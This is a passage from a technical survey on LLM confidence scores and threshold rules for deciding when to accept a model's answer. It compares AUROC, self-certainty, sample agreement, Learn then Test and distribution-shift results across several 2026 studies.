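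A threshold of 0.5 is stricter for some scores than for others. The trained predictor's scores tend to be low, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers, so 0.5 rejects more answers than it would with a calibrated score. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and ranking the five scores by AUROC gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

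The grades are also approximate. SQuAD's validation questions often have several reference answers, and with only one reference per question, measured accuracy would fall from 81% to 74%. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study. They proposed the trained predictor and their code is not public, so its lead over the other scores needs independent replication. The judge score and stated confidence came from a small model, and a larger one might assess its answers better.

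Stated confidence was also a weak guide to correctness in larger models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen 3 235B and two Gemma models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for a score based on the probabilities of the answer options. On MMLU-Pro, one of the two sets, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100.

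Kumaran argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how willing a model is to commit to its answer. After each model had answered and stated its confidence, a second prompt asked whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know", a choice the first prompt hadn't mentioned. Stated confidence on the 0–100 scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. The difference was 0.02 for the option probabilities. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but predicted correctness at close to chance. A threshold on stated confidence may therefore mostly reproduce a decision the model would have made itself.

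In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were generally more confident in answers presented as their own than in those presented as a user's. For one cluster of incorrect answers, confidence was near zero when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. The distributions for correct and incorrect answers were not clearly different.

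### Confidence that depends on which answer the model gives

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on 3,888 two-dimensional brain MRI slices. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model classified slices by whether they showed a tumor or gross abnormality and gave a stated confidence from 0 to 100.

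The researchers tried every possible threshold after seeing the grades, so the results show the best the gate could do on these answers. On the patients' slices, no threshold for any model kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less. With a limit of 10%, the gate could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of slices, and no more than 2.5% for any other model.

Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumor and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no tumor, its average confidence was 0.905 whether that answer was right or wrong.

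To see how this affects the overall relationship, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when correct answers have higher average confidence:

covariance = *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)(PPV − NPV) + covariance within each answer

Here *q* is the share of answers that report a tumor, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average confidences of "tumor" and "no tumor" answers. PPV is the share of "tumor" answers that are correct, and NPV is the share of "no tumor" answers that are correct. The last term is the average of the covariances within the two groups of answers, weighted by how often the model gives each answer.

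For Gemma-4-12B, *μ*₁ is higher than *μ*₀. On the patients' slices, 83% of its "tumor" answers and about 44% of its "no tumor" answers were correct, so the first term is positive. On the healthy volunteers' slices, every "tumor" answer was wrong and every "no tumor" answer was right, so PPV is 0, NPV is 1 and the first term is negative. The correlation between confidence and correctness on the volunteers' slices was −0.82. For all eight models, the correlation changed sign between the two populations, although for some it was close to zero in both.

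If confidence mostly depends on the answer, a developer could ignore confidence and accept answers by type. The researchers tested this with a rule that accepts all "tumor" answers, all "no tumor" answers, or everything, whichever covers the most slices within the error limit. The table shows how much of the patients' slices each method covered with a 20% error limit. For the other three models, neither method could accept any slices.

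| Model | Confidence gate | Rule that ignores confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 0% |

The gate's large advantage with Qwen3.6-27B depends on a small difference in error rate. About 20.2% of that model's "tumor" answers were wrong, just over the limit, so the simpler rule could not accept them as a group. The gate met the limit by rejecting a few of them. Confidence added more for Gemma-4-12B at the 10% limit, where accepting all "tumor" answers would have meant a 17% error rate.

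A score driven by the type of answer also becomes less reliable when the mix of cases changes. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices so that 10% instead of 70% showed an abnormality. Gemma-4-12B was more confident in its "tumor" answers, but the error rate among them rose from 17% to 81%. Qwen3.6-27B's average confidence differed by only 0.01 between the largest and smallest lesions, although it found the largest nearly twice as often.

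Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference labels, which are based on outlines drawn from several types of scan. A lesion may not be visible in the single slice that the model saw. The researchers repeated the test on four models, using only large lesions and negative slices far from any outlined area. They still found no usable threshold at the 5% limit. Results at the looser limits were less stable, and GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at the 20% limit rose from 2.5% to 56%.

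### Scores from token probabilities

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the probabilities of every token the model could have written:

self-certainty = −(1/*nV*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(*V* × *p*ᵢⱼ)

The answer has *n* tokens, the vocabulary has *V*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token *j* at position *i*. The score is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability and rises as the probabilities become more concentrated.

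With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty at one position is 0.43 if the token probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.32 if they are 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01. Perplexity is the same in both cases if the model writes the first token. Self-certainty is higher in the second case because the model gives two tokens a probability of only 0.01 each, even though it also has a strong alternative to the token it wrote.

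Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Level 4 of MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. The self-certainty scores of correct and incorrect answers clustered around different values. Perplexity did not clearly separate the two groups, and responses with no final answer tended to get better perplexity scores. Many of these had stopped early or repeated themselves, and repeated text has low perplexity because each token is easy to predict. On another mathematics benchmark, longer responses also tended to score better on every measure they plotted except self-certainty.

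Kang and colleagues show the separation as histograms, which are hard to compare with the AUROCs in other studies. The histograms also pool answers to different questions. Average self-certainty generally fell as problems became harder, for both correct and incorrect answers. Level 4 problems vary in difficulty, so some of the separation probably reflects how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is correct.

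Picking the highest-scored answer to each question removes this effect, because all the candidates answer the same question. On MATH, the first usable answer was correct 49.1% of the time.

| Method | 8 answers per question | 64 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |

Both scores therefore help somewhat to identify the right answer, but less than a vote does. Choosing answers by perplexity became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, as expected from the earlier mathematics when many of the highest-scored answers are wrong.

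Zhou and colleagues report less favorable results for self-certainty, which they computed from the 20 most likely tokens. For both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma 4 model, self-certainty separated right from wrong answers to the same question better than entropy or the highest token probability, which both had within-question AUROCs near or below 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B, every measure they tried, including self-certainty, was close to chance.

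Token scores also depend on what kind of text the model writes. In all five of Zhou and colleagues' models, digits, mathematical symbols and formatting received higher average certainty than ordinary words. An answer with more equations can therefore score higher without being more likely to be right. The later pieces of a word also received higher certainty than the first, probably because the first piece largely determines the rest. Dropping these later pieces did not consistently help, but averaging over only the final answer best separated right from wrong answers to the same question for four of the five models. Alves and Vermeersch also separated right from wrong answers much better using the answer field alone. Formatting and a longer explanation made up four fifths of their model's output.

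### How accurate the model has to be

A model that gets most questions wrong may also give little information about which of its answers are right. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied this with classifiers that recognize what a person is doing from video or wearable sensors. A robot could use such a classifier to decide whether to act or wait.

The researchers trained the same type of classifier on different amounts of the training data, from 5% to 70%, with three random seeds for each amount. For each classifier, they measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. They called the ranking reliable once the correlation's 95% interval was above zero for all three seeds and the correlation's standard deviation across seeds was below 0.05.

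| Dataset | Activities | Test samples | Accuracy of the main model | Accuracy at which the ranking became reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |

The required accuracy varied too much for a developer to reuse it on another task. A ranking can pass the reliability test and still be weak, because the test requires only a consistently positive correlation. On EGO4D, where the main model was above the required accuracy, AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.67. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would share about three quarters of their area. Acting on only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, so the weak ranking has some use if the robot can wait most of the time.

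Gaus and colleagues compared seven uncertainty scores on EGO4D. Four came directly from the classifier's output probabilities, two from running it 30 times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and one from averaging three separately trained classifiers. With thresholds set to give the same coverage, each of the other six scores agreed with the standard entropy score on at least 97.8% of decisions to act or wait. The seven robot scores all drew on the output probabilities of similar classifiers. Alves and Vermeersch found much larger differences between scores that drew on different information, such as the model's internal state or its written assessment of an answer.

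None of this helped when a person did an activity that was not in the classifier's training data. With a fifth of the activities held out, the AUROC for telling new activities from known ones was 0.35 on EGO4D, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.49 on iAssist. The EGO4D model tended to give new activities higher confidence scores than known ones, probably because it matched the new ones to similar activities from training.

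The brain MRI results also suggest that weak models' confidence scores are not very informative. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative slices) of 0.50, and none of the eight models reached 0.70 on the patients' slices. Gemma-4-12B had the highest, at 0.66, and was the only model whose confidence scores were of much use at the 10% limit. Eight models on one task are too few to establish a general relationship.

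### The same model on different questions

Overlap can also change a lot between sets of questions, even for the same model. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs for GPT-4.1's answers to four sets of questions. The first score in the table is the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and the random forest is a predictor trained on graded answers.

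| Score | CSQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the two curves would overlap by about 38% on SciQ and 81% on SimpleQA when the score is the model's own probability. Semantic entropy was much worse than the model's own probability on SciQ and clearly better on SimpleQA, so a developer who chose between them using one set could pick the worse score for the other. The trained predictor was the best of the three on every set, though only slightly on SciQ.

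Six models of the same kind as Laya had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.90 in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026).

### Agreement between samples

Agreement between samples often separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models and sampled five answers per prompt from each model. They took the majority answer as the model's final answer. Their score, answer instability, is the entropy of the five answers.

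Of the 520 final answers, 421 came from five matching samples, and 40 of these (9.5%) were wrong. Of the other 99, 61 (62%) were wrong. A gate that accepts an answer only when all five samples match would accept 91% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. This gap of 51 percentage points is wider than the gap for any untrained score in Alves and Vermeersch's table at a threshold of 0.5, but narrower than the gap for their trained predictor. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

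AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, and its interval ran from 0.51 to 0.77. Results also varied by task.

| Task | Final answers | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 200 | 12 | 0.68 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 200 | 59 | 0.66 |
| Following a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits | 120 | 30 | 0.96 |

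The 0.96 is little evidence of how well agreement works as a confidence score. For the constraint tasks, Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each response obeyed the instruction, then measured the entropy of the pass or fail results. The score therefore already includes the grade of every sample, and a system with such a program could check its answer directly. The mathematics figure is based on only 12 errors, so the earlier formula gives an interval of about ± 0.14.

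Forty wrong answers had perfect agreement, meaning the model gave the same answer in all five samples. The agreement score cannot distinguish these errors from correct answers that also had perfect agreement. More samples might reveal some disagreement, but not where the model consistently makes the same mistake.

Sampled answers can also disagree because a question has several correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on questions with six, while confidence based on semantic entropy fell from 61 to 45 on a 100-point scale. If a system receives both kinds of question, a single threshold will tend to reject answers to the questions with six correct answers, even though the model gets those right more often.

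Instability also gives all five sampled answers to a question the same score, so it cannot rank them. It can still help a system decide whether to trust its majority answer.

### Why grades and scores cannot show that sampling again helps

Grading a rejected answer shows whether it was wrong, but not whether the next answer would be better. Of the answers that Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor rejected, 57% were correct. Replacing them all would therefore raise accuracy only if the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers replaced by correct ones) were more than 1.3 times the harm rate (the share of correct answers replaced by wrong ones). The study measured neither rate because it collected only one answer per question for this score.

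That answer came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also used greedy decoding. Asking the same question again would normally return the same answer, so a system that resampled would have to add randomness. The new answers could then differ from the greedy ones in accuracy and score distribution.

Researchers can answer part of this with datasets that have many samples per question, such as Kang and colleagues' dataset, which has 64. They can treat one logged answer as the original and another as its replacement, then count recoveries and harms. This works only when the replacement is a fresh draw under the same conditions. If the second attempt uses a new prompt or shows the model its first answer, they need a new experiment.

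The response to low confidence can greatly affect results. In Gaus and colleagues' robot simulation, an uncertain robot normally waited. When the researchers made it drive straight ahead instead, collisions and total cost rose substantially, even though the uncertainty scores had not changed.

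## What happens to a threshold on answers it was not set on

A developer has to set a threshold on one group of graded answers and then use it on new ones, whereas Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried their thresholds on answers whose grades they had already seen. Selective accuracy is often lower on the new answers, partly because the threshold worked better on the first group by chance and partly because the new answers may be of a different kind. Statistical methods can correct for the effect of chance, but not for a change in the kind of answers.

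### Why a threshold that looked good disappoints

Suppose a developer wants at least 95% of accepted answers to be correct, and one threshold has a true selective accuracy of 93%. If it accepts 100 answers in the sample, there is a 29% chance that at least 95 of them will be correct and the threshold will appear to meet the target.

The risk is higher when the developer tests many thresholds and keeps one that passes. If ten thresholds each had a true accuracy of 93% and the developer tested each on its own sample, at least one would pass 97% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same sample accept many of the same answers, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the risk rises more slowly as the developer tests more of them.

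Developers usually want the lowest threshold that meets the target, because it accepts the most answers. The procedure Brom calls the point rule starts with the lowest threshold and raises it until the observed accuracy reaches the target. If true accuracy rises steadily with the threshold, the search stops close to the point where true accuracy equals the target, and chance determines which side it stops on, so the gate misses its target about half the time. Grading more answers makes the typical shortfall smaller but barely reduces how often one occurs. A threshold at the highest rejected score is also unstable, because a single answer determines it.

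### A lower bound on selective accuracy

A safer rule requires strong evidence that the true accuracy reaches the target. Suppose the target is 95% and a threshold accepts *n* answers, of which *c* are correct. The developer calculates the probability of getting at least *c* correct answers if the true accuracy were exactly 95%, and uses the threshold only if that probability is 5% or less. This is the same as requiring a 95% lower confidence bound on selective accuracy to be at least 95%.

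The calculation is simplest when every accepted answer is correct. If a gate's true accuracy is 95%, the probability that *n* accepted answers are all correct is 0.95^*n*. This is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so the developer needs 59 accepted answers without an error to bring it below 5%. The same arithmetic gives the minimum of 59 incorrect answers in Neyman–Pearson classification, but here the 59 are all answers that the gate accepts. A 99% accuracy target needs 299. Each error raises the number required.

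| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed for a 95% target | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 100% |
| 1 | 93 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 124 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 181 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 311 | 97.1% |

When scores overlap heavily, these numbers can be very hard to reach. In the earlier example of two bell curves one standard deviation apart, a threshold of 0.935 gives a selective accuracy of 95% but accepts only 2.9% of answers. The developer would have to grade about 2,000 answers to get 59 accepted ones, and the chance that all 59 are correct would be only one in twenty. A threshold of 0.96 has a true accuracy of 96.2%, above the target, but accepts only 1.4% of answers. To have an 80% chance of passing the test at that threshold, the developer would need about 1,900 accepted answers, which means grading more than 130,000.

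### Learn then Test

The lower bound protects against luck at a single threshold, but a developer who tries many thresholds can still find one that passes by chance. The Learn then Test procedure deals with this by testing thresholds in a fixed order. As Brom applies it, the developer starts with the highest threshold, works downwards and stops at the first failure, skipping any threshold that accepts too few answers to pass even without an error. The last threshold that passed becomes the gate's threshold.

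The table below uses an invented sample of 1,000 graded answers and a target accuracy of 95%. The last column gives the probability of observing an accuracy at least this high if the true accuracy were 95%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Correct | Observed accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 99 | 99% | 3.7% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 288 | 96% | 26% |
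| 0.75 | 500 | 484 | 96.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 570 | 95% | 55% |

Learn then Test skips 0.95, passes 0.90 and 0.85, and stops at 0.80. It therefore sets the threshold at 0.85, where the gate accepts 200 answers. The point rule would choose 0.70 and accept 600.

The guarantee comes from stopping at the first failure. As the procedure moves down the list, it may reach a threshold whose true accuracy is below the target. It can choose a bad threshold only if the first such threshold passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other thresholds are on the list. So with probability at least 95%, the procedure either chooses a threshold that meets the target or chooses none. This holds for any sample size and any score distribution.

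Brom also studied a Beta rule, which takes the lowest threshold that passes, even if a higher one failed. In the table it would choose 0.75 and accept 500 answers. Its test starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, updates on the graded answers, and requires a 95% probability that the accuracy exceeds the target. An error-free sample then needs 58 accepted answers to pass, instead of 59. The rule often accepts more answers than Learn then Test, but it has no equivalent guarantee because it can continue past a failed threshold.

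The Learn then Test guarantee depends on the graded and future answers being exchangeable, which in practice means that both are random draws from the same source. The developer should also fix the list of candidate thresholds before looking at the graded answers. The guarantee covers accepted answers as a group, so any one of them can still be wrong.

### How the rules performed on typed decision models

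Brom compared the rules on typed decision models, which choose among options supplied by the caller and return a probability for each. The models were Jev 1.13, available only through an API, and several versions of Laya. Most of the data came from MASSIVE, a collection of short requests in 52 locales (languages as used in particular places). For each request, the model had to pick the right intent from five options.

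Brom treated a set of graded items, usually 2,000, as the entire population in order to know the true accuracy at every threshold. Brom then drew thousands of calibration samples from the set, used each rule to choose a threshold on each sample, and checked whether accuracy across the whole set fell below the target at that threshold. Brom calls the target a promise, and counts it as broken if a rule clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the samples.

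The point rule's guarantee failed in 147 of 190 combinations of model, data and target, while Learn then Test's failed in none. The table shows averages for the three kinds of model.

| Model | Combinations | Samples that missed the target, point rule | Samples that missed the target, Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000, point rule | Accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
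| Jev 1.13 | 18 | 29% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 48% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya after fine-tuning | 90 | 32% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

In the main comparison on Portuguese and English requests, the point rule never missed when the model was already accurate enough without a gate. In the other cases it missed in 39% to 53% of samples, close to the predicted 50%. Learn then Test was much more reliable but accepted fewer answers, especially from Laya as released, the weakest model. Some of that reliability comes from accepting nothing, because Brom counted a sample with no acceptable threshold as a success.

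The Beta rule accepted more answers on average than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 combinations and fewer in none. It clearly failed to meet its guarantee in one combination, and the result was uncertain in six others. With the fine-tuned Laya, it sent about 14 more answers to a person than the point rule did for each wrong answer it avoided. That is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer is worse than doing 14 extra reviews.

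For Jev, this required 78 to 92 reviews, largely because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. In one half of the Portuguese data, 728 of 1,000 answers scored exactly 1.00, so no threshold could separate them. Of these, 724 (99.5%) were correct. A gate with a true accuracy of exactly 99% would do at least that well 15% of the time, so this result is not strong evidence that the true accuracy is above 99%. With a 99% target, the Beta rule found no acceptable threshold in more than half of the random splits.

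Small samples cause the same problem. With 250 calibration items and a 99% target, neither Learn then Test nor the Beta rule could accept any threshold. The point rule still chose a threshold, which missed the target in 50% to 65% of the splits.

### When the new answers are different

Sampling repeatedly from one set of answers guarantees that the calibration and test data match, so Brom also tested the thresholds on about 3,000 new Portuguese requests and 3,000 new English ones from other parts of MASSIVE. The results were similar to the earlier ones in four of six cases. In the other two, Learn then Test and the Beta rule both missed their targets too often.

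In one failure, a fine-tuned Laya had a 99% target. Its overall accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original requests to 96.5% on the new ones, and Learn then Test missed the target in 30% of samples and the Beta rule in 41%. In the other, the English version of Laya was about as accurate as before, but its confidence ranked the new answers differently. With a 95% target, Learn then Test missed in 6.1% of samples and the Beta rule in 10.9%. The guarantee can therefore fail even when the new requests come from another part of the same dataset.

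Changing the language had a much larger effect. Brom used English requests to set a threshold for Jev with a 95% target, then applied it to separate requests in 51 other locales. The target held in only 8 of them, whichever rule set the threshold. In each of the other 43, between 31% and 100% of calibration samples produced a threshold that missed the target.

The English threshold accepted more than 99% of English requests, and 96.2% of the accepted answers were correct, only 1.2 points above the target. The locales that missed the target were exactly those where Jev's accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower than in English. Jev's calibration error was at most 0.03 in every locale, so a developer who checked only calibration would probably not have noticed the missed targets.

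Setting a separate threshold for each language helped, but did not always work. Brom set each locale's threshold for Laya as released on 1,000 requests and checked it on another 1,000. The point rule met the target in 3 of 51 locales, and Learn then Test met it in 35. The typical Learn then Test threshold accepted only 45 answers per 1,000, compared with 257 for the point rule. With so few accepted answers to check, the result for any one locale is uncertain.

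Ordinary typing mistakes can also make a threshold miss its target. Brom set thresholds on clean text with a 95% target, then added typing errors to 10% of the words, swapped some neighboring words, and removed accents, capitals and punctuation. Jev's accuracy on English requests fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but the share of calibration samples that missed the target rose from zero to 75%. For the fine-tuned Laya, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.9% and the share rose from zero to 97%. A developer should therefore calibrate on text with the kinds of mistakes users make.

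When the questions keep changing, the developer can set the threshold again on recent graded answers. Brom simulated streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In one simulation, new kinds of requests appeared, and an unchanged gate fell below 95% accuracy in 94% of the later blocks of 500 requests. Rerunning Learn then Test for each block cut that share to 37%. In another simulation, the correct labels for some requests changed, and rerunning it cut the share from 96% to 21%.

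These updates required people to label many requests, 302 of every 1,000 in the first simulation and 572 in the second, mostly because the stricter gate sent them more. Even then, many blocks were below the target, so updating the threshold reduces the damage from a change but cannot prevent it.

### Thresholds near the top of the incorrect scores

Learn then Test limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A threshold at the edge of the rejection band instead limits the share of wrong answers that the gate accepts. *Give Up to Get More* reports the closest measurements of how such a threshold performs on new questions. Its scores came from reward models, separate models trained to rate answers, so the results may not carry over to a model's confidence in its own answers.

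The reward models scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems from MATH500 and science questions from GPQA. The researcher set each threshold to accept 1% or 5% of the incorrect answers to some of the problems, then measured acceptance on held-out problems. The results are averages over 20 random splits. A 1% target puts the threshold just below the scores of the highest-scoring incorrect answers.

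| Reward model and questions | AUROC | Correct accepted, 1% target | Incorrect accepted, 1% target | Correct accepted, 5% target | Incorrect accepted, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, MATH500 | 0.88 | 36.8% | 1.0% | 71.7% | 5.1% |
| Eurus PRM, MATH500 | 0.67 | 14.6% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 5.2% |
| GRM, MATH500 | 0.64 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| ArmorRM, GPQA | 0.57 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
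| Eurus PRM, GPQA | 0.55 | 11.0% | 9.4% | 11.0% | 9.3% |

Even the best reward model rejected almost two thirds of correct answers at the 1% target. AUROC was also a poor predictor of how the other reward models would do. On MATH500, Eurus PRM and GRM had similar AUROCs, but at the 5% target Eurus PRM accepted 31% of correct answers and GRM accepted 7%, barely more than the percentage of incorrect answers it accepted.

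The stricter target was also harder to hit on new problems. On GPQA, six of the nine reward models accepted more than twice as many incorrect answers as the 1% target allowed. One likely cause is that the highest-scoring incorrect answers come from only a few problems, so the threshold depends heavily on which problems are in the calibration half. Eurus PRM accepted about 9% of incorrect GPQA answers at both targets, probably because it gave many answers its top score.

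Results were worse on problems that the model solved less than 30% of the time. At the 1% target, the two reward models tested on each set accepted between 2% and 15% of correct answers. On the hard GPQA problems, Qwen PRM with a 5% target accepted 3% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, so an accepted answer was less likely to be correct than one chosen at random.

Each extra draw is another chance for a wrong answer to pass even a strict threshold. In a simulation on the hard MATH500 problems with up to 16 draws each, a perfect check would have found a correct answer to 97.7% of the problems. With Qwen PRM and a 5% target, 46% of problems ended with a correct accepted answer and 38% with a wrong one. Lowering the target to 1% cut the share with a wrong answer to 10%, but it also cut the share with a correct one to 18%.

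### When no threshold is good enough

A developer who requires strong evidence may find that no threshold passes. This happened when *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds on the confidence that GPT-5 mini stated for its answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure facts.

I-CALM is a prompt that asks the model for its confidence and tells it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model declined to answer, a second prompt made it guess, so every question had an answer and a confidence score.

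The prompt can let a model decide which questions to answer, without any threshold. GPT-5 mini chose to answer 81% of the questions it would get right and 36% of those it would get wrong. A threshold on stated confidence with the same coverage did slightly better, accepting 82% of correct answers and 34% of incorrect ones. For Llama-3-8B, the prompt did much better than a threshold. It accepted 81% of correct answers and 32% of incorrect ones, while the threshold accepted 64% and 36%. A model's decision to answer can therefore contain information that its stated confidence lacks.

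Zong and colleagues used 20% of the questions to set a threshold with a guarantee and the other 80% to check it. They tested 101 thresholds and divided the allowed 5% risk of failure equally among them. This method, the Bonferroni correction, lets a developer test thresholds in any order and choose any that passes, but it makes each test much stricter. If none of the accepted answers are wrong, a threshold needs 73 of them to pass at an error limit of 10%, compared with 29 if the developer tests only one threshold.

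| Limit on errors among accepted answers | Answers accepted in the check | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | – |
| 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 30% | 43% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 34% |

Whenever the gate accepted anything, the error rate stayed below the limit, but with a 10% limit the gate rejected everything. The same happened with two simpler versions of the prompt. Zong and colleagues attribute the rejections to the small calibration set and the Bonferroni correction. Overlap in the scores probably contributed too, because even among the most confident sixth of answers, 14% were wrong. With a less strict correction, which tested thresholds in order from ten starting points, the gate still rejected everything at the 10% limit, and for the full I-CALM prompt it also rejected everything at the 20% limit.

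The right threshold also depended on the prompt. With a 40% limit, the threshold was 0.52 when the prompt offered no reward for "I don't know", 0.37 with the reward, and 0.26 with the reward and the principles. The three thresholds accepted similar shares of answers, 58% to 61%, with almost the same error rates. A developer who changes the prompt should therefore set the threshold again, even if the model and questions stay the same.

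A larger calibration set will not help if no group of answers is accurate enough. Brom found this on LIAR2, where a model reads a political claim and predicts which of six ratings a fact-checker gave it. No rule could accept any answers at a 90% or 95% target, and Jev was right on only 9 of its 20 most confident answers. The claim alone may not contain enough information to predict the exact rating. When the question was only whether the rating was on the true or the false side, the 100 most confident answers were right 95% to 97% of the time, so a developer who can accept this less detailed answer gets a usable gate.

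### When the scores are good and the threshold is wrong

Decisions can be poor even when the scores do not overlap. Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, gave Jev simple sums such as 674 + 27 − 60, each with three possible answers and a "None" option. Jev picked the right number 99% of the time when it was listed. When it was missing, Jev chose "None" only 7% of the time and usually picked a wrong number.

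In a variation, the researchers asked Jev to choose "true" or "false" for each number separately. The probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.985 for separating right numbers from wrong ones. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by only about 12%. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, Jev judged all three numbers correctly in only 88 of 200 problems. Many wrong numbers scored above 0.5, although right ones usually scored higher. A developer who looked only at the decisions might have replaced the score when all it needed was a higher threshold.

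Zhong and colleagues then showed that moving a threshold could help with the original four options. Jev usually gave "None" a higher probability when the right answer was missing, even if one of the numbers had a higher probability still. They therefore chose "None" whenever its probability reached a threshold set on separate development problems. On new problems, correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy when the right answer was present fell only from 99% to 97%.

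The new threshold loses 2 points when the right answer is present and gains 72 when it is missing. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the new threshold is better overall when the right answer is missing in more than about 3% of problems. The test problems were similar to the ones used to set the threshold, so other tasks may need a different value.

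## Experiments in which low confidence triggers another attempt

An experiment in which low confidence triggers another attempt can show whether the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whether new attempts are triggered often enough to matter, and whether they correct more answers than they spoil. Any of these can be true without the others. An experiment that reports only the ranking and the final accuracy leaves out how often low confidence triggered another attempt and how those attempts changed the answers.

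### Choosing again among five candidates

Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ReThinker*, use perplexity to decide whether a model should reconsider a choice. Their system makes five parallel attempts at each question, with web search and code execution, and produces five candidate answers. A selector, a language model instructed to check the candidates, picks one and explains why. The system then computes the perplexity of that explanation. According to the paper's description, high perplexity triggers further rounds, in which the selector is given its earlier choices, their perplexities and the candidates in a new order. If the selector's choices differ between rounds, a final pass chooses among the candidates picked so far.

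No round produces a new answer, so choosing again can help only when at least one candidate is right. Tang and colleagues tested the system's parts on 500 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, using Huawei's OpenPangu model. At least one candidate was right for 216 of the problems. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Selector | Right selections out of 500 | Share of the 216 |
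|---|---|---|
| One selection | 141 | 65% |
| Repeated selection | 147 | 68% |
| Repeated selection with perplexity guidance | 150 | 69% |
| The same, with candidates reordered each round | 153 | 71% |

Perplexity guidance therefore added a net three correct selections. Tang and colleagues do not report gains and losses separately. Even if the guided selector gained three problems and lost none, the paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, because three changes all go the same way by chance one time in four. If it gained 13 and lost 10, the p-value would be about 0.68.

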